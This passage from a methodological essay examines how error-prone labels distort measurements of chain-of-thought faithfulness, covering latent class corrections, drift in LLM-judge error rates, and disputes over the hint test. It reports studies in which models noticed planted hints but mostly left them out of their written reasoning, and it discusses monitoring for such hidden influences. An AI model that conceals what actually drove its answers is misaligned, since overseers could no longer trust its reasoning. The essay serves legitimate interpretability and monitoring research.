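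Three tests can identify the error rates within a single group, since eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven pieces of information for seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues give the solution. Let v = p(1 − p), let c12 be the covariance between the verdicts of tests 1 and 2, and let T be the average product of all three tests' deviations from their own flag rates. If the errors are independent within each class, then

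c12 = v × J1 × J2 (and likewise for the other pairs)

T = v(1 − 2p) × J1 × J2 × J3

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances gives (1 − 2p)²/v, which depends only on p. The sign of T shows whether p is above or below one half. Once p is known, the covariances give each test's J.

This calculation has exactly as many equations as unknowns, so it can't be used to test its own assumptions, although some failures would show up as impossible results. Terms for shared errors can be added, but a good fit doesn't show that those terms are right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues of methods for medical tests without a gold standard, cites studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fit the data well but gave different accuracies. Bayesian versions use outside evidence about the tests, so their results are only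 as good as that evidence.

Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges that graded whether AI agents had succeeded at tasks. As the judges' errors became more dependent on one another, the average error in the estimated success rate rose from 0.009 to 0.034. A method that also used human labels for a random 10% of the cases kept the error below 0.01. In one worked example, the three-judge formula gave a success rate of 0.502 when the true rate was 0.525. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained widened this estimate to a range of 0.413 to 0.597. With real data, a researcher would need human labels or other outside evidence to know how much dependence to allow for.

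For faithfulness, a latent class model works best with tests that differ in how they work, such as a human annotator, a metric based on internal activity and a planted hint, all of which must be applied to the same chains. Two model judges and a list of text patterns are less suitable, because all three depend on what the chain says.

### Whether error rates carry over to other models and tasks

Measuring label error rates is expensive, so researchers will want to reuse them for new models and new questions. If the true rates have changed, the effect on the metric's corrected accuracy depends on which rate changed. Suppose a team has measured a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for its labels and applies these rates to a new test set with the prevalence and the metric of our running example. If the labels' sensitivity on the new set is actually 0.70, the metric's corrected sensitivity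 is still correct at 0.80, but its corrected specificity is 0.76 when it should be 0.80. If instead the labels' specificity has fallen to 0.90, the metric's corrected sensitivity drops to 0.72.

Estimates of how common unfaithfulness is go wrong as well. Ameur and colleagues derived the size of the error for the Rogan–Gladen formula. In our notation, with "old" for the assumed rates and "new" for the rates that actually apply, the estimated prevalence is off by

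[p × (new SeL − old SeL) + (1 − p) × (old SpL − new SpL)] / old JL

If the labels' sensitivity has fallen from 0.85 to 0.70, a true prevalence of 30% appears to be 24%. The effects of changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel, so a correct prevalence estimate doesn't prove that the rates have stayed the same.

Research on model judges suggests that such changes can be large. Most of it concerns whether answers are correct or tasks successful, so it shows what can happen to faithfulness labels but not how often it does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a standard benchmark. The table gives each judge's Youden's index, measured against the answer key:

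| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 | Answers by Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma 3's, and sampling error can't explain the difference. Accuracy also differed between subjects. Mistral Large had an index of 0.397 on Gemma 3's mathematics answers and 0.094 on its biology answers.

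These differences were large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma 3's apparent deficit grew to 33 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points.

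Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a good reason not to use the same error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. In the mathematics results, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but corrections with shared rates still made Gemma 3 appear significantly less accurate.

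The length of a record may also affect error rates. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that graded AI agents' work on websites. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful attempts on the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. Longer tasks may also be harder to grade for other reasons, so this doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

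Faithfulness labels could have the same problem. In *Lie to Me*, the median length of a model's reasoning ranged from 827 tokens (word pieces) for MiniMax-M2.5 to 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B. The pipeline's panel of judges saw only 4,000 characters of each text. At a typical four characters per token, that would cover all of the median MiniMax text but only about a quarter of the median OLMo text. If a model mentioned the hint only after that point, in words that the text patterns didn't match, the panel would have missed it. The pipeline may therefore label faithful chains as unfaithful more often for models that write at length.

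Researchers could measure separate error rates for every combination of properties such as length and task, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated a case with 48 such groups and required at least five human labels of each class in a group. The groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of the target data with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error in the estimated success rate was 0.077.

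They got much better results by collecting human labels for a random 12% of the target data. Their method predicts the human label for every case from the judge's verdict and the other known features, then uses the random sample to remove the average error in those predictions. The estimated success rate was off by about 0.02 on average, and the method works even if the judge's error rates differ in other data. Concentrating the human labels on the most uncertain cases helped only slightly. In a separate simulation, labeling uniformly at random gave a variance 7.7% above the lowest possible.

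A faithfulness study could do the same by having experts check a random sample of its test set. This would give the metric's accuracy without using error rates from an earlier study. But Ameur and colleagues treat the human labels as correct. Experts also make errors when they judge whether a hint produced the answer, and nobody has measured their error rates.

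## Whether there is one truth for the labels to miss

Every correction and bound so far assumes that an explanation is either faithful or unfaithful, and that the only difficulty is finding out which. Some researchers doubt this. If faithfulness comes in degrees, where to draw the line between the two classes is a choice. And if the definition of faithfulness is incomplete, two careful labelers can disagree without either making a mistake.

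### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies a much larger computation, so it always loses information, and on some inputs it will depart from what the model did. Anyone who searches long enough can therefore find a counterexample to any explanation method. They wanted criteria for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, but left them to later work. These criteria might depend on the model, the task or the type of input.

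A researcher can still build a two-by-two table from a sliding scale by choosing a cutoff, as doctors do for high blood pressure. The metric's true sensitivity then depends on the cutoff. Suppose the explanations of the running example differ in how faithful they are, and that both the labels and the metric make more mistakes near the cutoff:

| Degree of faithfulness | Explanations | Labels flag | Metric flags |
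|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the cutoff | 200 | 190 | 180 |
| Just below | 100 | 65 | 60 |
| Just above | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Far above | 600 | 15 | 90 |

The labels still have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and the metric still has 0.80 for both. But if a more lenient researcher counts the explanations just below the cutoff as faithful, the metric's sensitivity becomes 180/200, or 0.90, and its specificity 600/800, or 0.75.

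Borderline cases also make the metric and the labels share mistakes, because the same explanations are hard for both. This can happen even when the metric and the labels work in completely different ways. If their errors are independent within each row of the table, they still share about 27 mistakes in total, compared with 16 under conditional independence. The correction would then give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.82.

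### What the definition leaves open

A faithfulness metric is only useful if people agree on what faithfulness means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Most researchers accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the position of the highlights, for example near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

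To test this possibility, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a model's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one model on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but the usual standard of faithfulness doesn't rule it out. They concluded that an explanation must also be accurate as its readers understand it.

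Shanklin and colleagues formalize this idea. To evaluate an explanation, a researcher must choose which changed inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one score. They call these three choices a faithfulness specification. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and showed that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

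The eight criteria apply to explanations that score the importance of each input feature or pick out the important ones. Two criteria check whether the importance scores predict changes in the model's output. Three check whether the output changes when the researcher removes or disturbs the important features. The other three check whether the important features are enough by themselves, by keeping only those features or disturbing the rest.

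These criteria can disagree even when nobody has measured anything wrongly. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features, and three explanations each rank a different pair of features highest:

| Top two features | Error in predicted effects (lower is better) | Score lost if only these remain (lower is better) | Score lost if these are removed (higher is better) |
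|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each column has a different winner, although we know everything about how this model behaves.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. Researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness and so disagree about which facts about the model matter. They may share a concept but specify it differently. Or they may agree on the specification but measure it with different accuracy. Better measurement can settle only the last kind of disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria differ in specification, so a researcher has to justify the choice of criterion by the purpose of the explanation.

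Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits joint effects evenly, which gives 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. The notice is defensible as a way to divide up responsibility for the score, but it serves the applicant badly if its purpose is to help them find errors in their record.

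The argument is convincing for these eight criteria, but it may not apply to disagreements about chain-of-thought. The framework includes only criteria that evaluate an explanation using the model's outputs on original and changed inputs, so the eight were bound to have much in common. Chain-of-thought metrics are more varied. Some are based on what the text mentions and others on what happens inside the model, and people who prefer one or the other may have different concepts of faithfulness.

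### Does a faithful explanation have to mention the hint?

The clearest dispute of this kind is about the hint test. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test counts incompleteness as unfaithfulness. No short text can report everything that influenced a model, so a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be accurate in what it reports.

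They applied two other metrics to chains that the hint test had labeled unfaithful. For the first, the reasoning is replaced with dots, and the chain counts as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of these chains passed in many settings, and 60% passed when a small Llama model was given a hint made of black squares next to an option. For the second, the model is trained to forget the content of one reasoning step at a time, and the chain counts as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way passed, on every task and with every type of hint. For larger models, up to 72% of the flagged chains passed the dots test with the black squares, but almost none did when the hint was in the question's metadata, except for one model on one dataset.

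Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question to estimate the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached about 0.9 at k = 16 for a small Gemma model but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for these models when the hint was the black squares or the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with k as evidence that many of the explanations were merely incomplete.

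Their last test measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. It gives the model the original question, without the hint, followed by the reasoning that it wrote when the hint was present:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer given original question and hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer given original question and original reasoning)

With the professor hint, this effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The models' reasoning therefore influenced their answers rather than only justifying them.

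These results show that reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning the hint, but they don't show that the reasoning gives a reader the reasons for the answer. In the algebra example at the start, the user's remark may have led Llama to write a derivation of option B, which may then have led it to choose B. The derivation would pass the dots test, but a reader wouldn't learn about the remark from it.

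The sampling result can also be read another way. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it, but a user who saw only one would usually find no mention. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were due to chance, the likelihood of finding one should grow similarly for every type of hint as more explanations are sampled. But for a hint that models almost never mention, the curve would be nearly flat, so the difference between hints doesn't show which reading is right.

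Their labels also had ordinary errors. The model used to detect whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were correct. Some of the chains labeled "unfaithful" must therefore have mentioned the hint. Their conclusions held when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

The best argument for the hint criterion is that the hint changed the answer. An explanation can reasonably leave out thousands of minor influences, but someone who asks why the model chose B needs to know what made the difference. Suppose a doctor gives sound medical reasons for prescribing a drug, but would have prescribed another if not for a payment from the manufacturer. Each stated reason may have played a part in the decision, but the explanation still misleads the patient. People who monitor models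 for improper influences are looking for this kind of omission.

The hint test is also practical because the researcher knows what the explanation should mention. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses hints toward wrong answers on open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly. The model is then unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

Lack of space is a weak explanation for why models leave hints out of their explanations if they can report them but usually don't. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this pattern on 11 models. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

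The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could have found the hint by looking at the question again. When told to look for hints in questions that had none, models still reported them in 68.2% of trials. The 20.7% also covers every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it, and an explanation that leaves out an ignored hint isn't hiding a reason for the answer.

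Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether models report a known influence, but they object to calling the result faithfulness. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also calls omitted hints "incompleteness", but treats incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. Better labels would not settle whether omitting a hint counts as unfaithfulness.

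### Training toward one metric

If all faithfulness metrics measured the same property with some noise, training a model to do better on one should usually improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They distinguish contextual metrics, which change the question or the written reasoning, from parametric metrics, which change the model's weights, as the forgetting test does. For each question, they sampled several chains, scored them with one metric, and trained the model toward the highest-scoring chain. They then measured the trained model with all the metrics.

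Training toward a contextual metric improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, and training toward the parametric metric improved contextual scores in 47 of 55. The four contextual metrics that damage or reword the reasoning agreed less with one another. Training toward one of them improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. If the metrics were unrelated, about half of the comparisons would show an improvement by chance.

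The clearest conflict was between the mistake-insertion and rewording tests. Training toward the mistake test lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a model does well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, but does well on the rewording test by keeping the same answer. A faithful explanation should pass both tests, so each probably measures only part of what researchers want.

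We should be careful about inferring more than this, because a metric's gains may fail to carry over if training exploited a quirk of that metric, even when the metrics have the same target. Gains can also carry over for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. On one of the two question sets, every trained model also became more accurate, which could have raised several scores at once. Sun and colleagues say they are measuring agreement between metrics, not validity.

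Other comparisons also find little agreement. Wang and colleagues compared a model's internal features with and without written reasoning. When the similarity was above the median, removing the shared features had an above-median effect on the answer 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two metrics to pick the most faithful explanations to include in prompts. The metrics often disagreed, and the choice between them affected how much the explanations helped.

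### Label error and the wrong target

A label can be wrong about what it is meant to measure, or it can correctly measure something other than what the researcher cares about. Young's classifiers show both. In one chain, the model described its answer as "most consistent with the expected format". The text patterns found no reference to the hint, but Sonnet interpreted the phrase as a reference to the question's metadata. If the labels are meant to record any reference to the hint, one of the two is wrong. In another chain, the model noted that a professor had suggested B, then reported reaching B through its own analysis. The patterns counted this as an acknowledgment. Sonnet didn't, because the chain never gave the suggestion as a reason. These labels can both be right, because the two classifiers measure different things.

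The formulas deal with labels that miss their own target. They give no warning when the target is the wrong one. Suppose we have 1,000 explanations of answers that a hint changed. One researcher calls an explanation unfaithful if it omits the hint, and another calls it unfaithful if the written steps had no effect on the answer. They test the same metric:

| Mentions the hint | Steps affect the answer | Explanations | Metric flags |
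|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 360 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 40 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 30 |

For omitted hints, the metric's true sensitivity is 400/600, or 0.67, and its specificity is 300/400, or 0.75. For steps without effect, its sensitivity and specificity are both 430/500, or 0.86.

If the labels record omitted hints perfectly, the correction leaves the sensitivity at 0.67, which is the right answer for the researcher who cares about omitted hints. Hiring better annotators or collecting more labels of the same kind would not bring the other researcher any closer to 0.86.

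That researcher could treat the omission labels as imperfect labels for steps without effect, with a sensitivity of 400/500, or 0.80, and a specificity of 300/500, or 0.60. The metric's corrected sensitivity would then be (500 × 0.60 − 100)/(600 − 400), or 1.00, and its corrected specificity would also be 1.00, so it would look perfect. The correction fails because the metric's errors are related to the labels' errors. The metric flags explanations that omit the hint more often than those that mention it, whether or not their steps affect the answer.

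The bounds are valid without independence and would include the true sensitivity, but they run from 0.40 to 1.00. Calculating them still requires the figures 0.80 and 0.60, which the researcher could learn only by testing the effect of the steps on at least a sample of explanations. It might be simpler to use those results as the labels.

### Stating the target

A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by defining exactly what the labels should identify. If "unfaithful" means that the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the metric again has a definite sensitivity, the labels have definite error rates, and the corrections and bounds apply under their usual conditions. *Lie to Me* reports a similar measure, the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. *CRoS* requires the reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence on the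 answer, which is stricter than requiring a mention.

Using planted hints narrows what the test can show about the metric. A sensitivity of 0.67 for omitted hints means that the metric detects two-thirds of the explanations that leave out a decisive hint of the kind tested. It may detect a different share of explanations that leave out other influences, such as a preference the model learned in training that no one planted or knows to look for.

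The target also has to be separate from the labeling procedure. If "unfaithful" means "flagged by the hint test", the labels are right by definition, even when the model switched to the hinted answer by chance. It would be better to define an explanation as unfaithful when the hint makes the answer more likely over many runs and the explanation doesn't mention the hint. A label based on a single pair of runs can then be wrong, so it makes sense to ask how often the labels are wrong.

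Researchers with several targets can report a result for each. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* uses three measures, including whether the explanation mentions the hint and whether it helps another model predict the answer to a related question. In the invented case, a team that monitors a model for hidden influences should use the sensitivity of 0.67. A team that reads the steps to find the source of an error would care more about 0.86.
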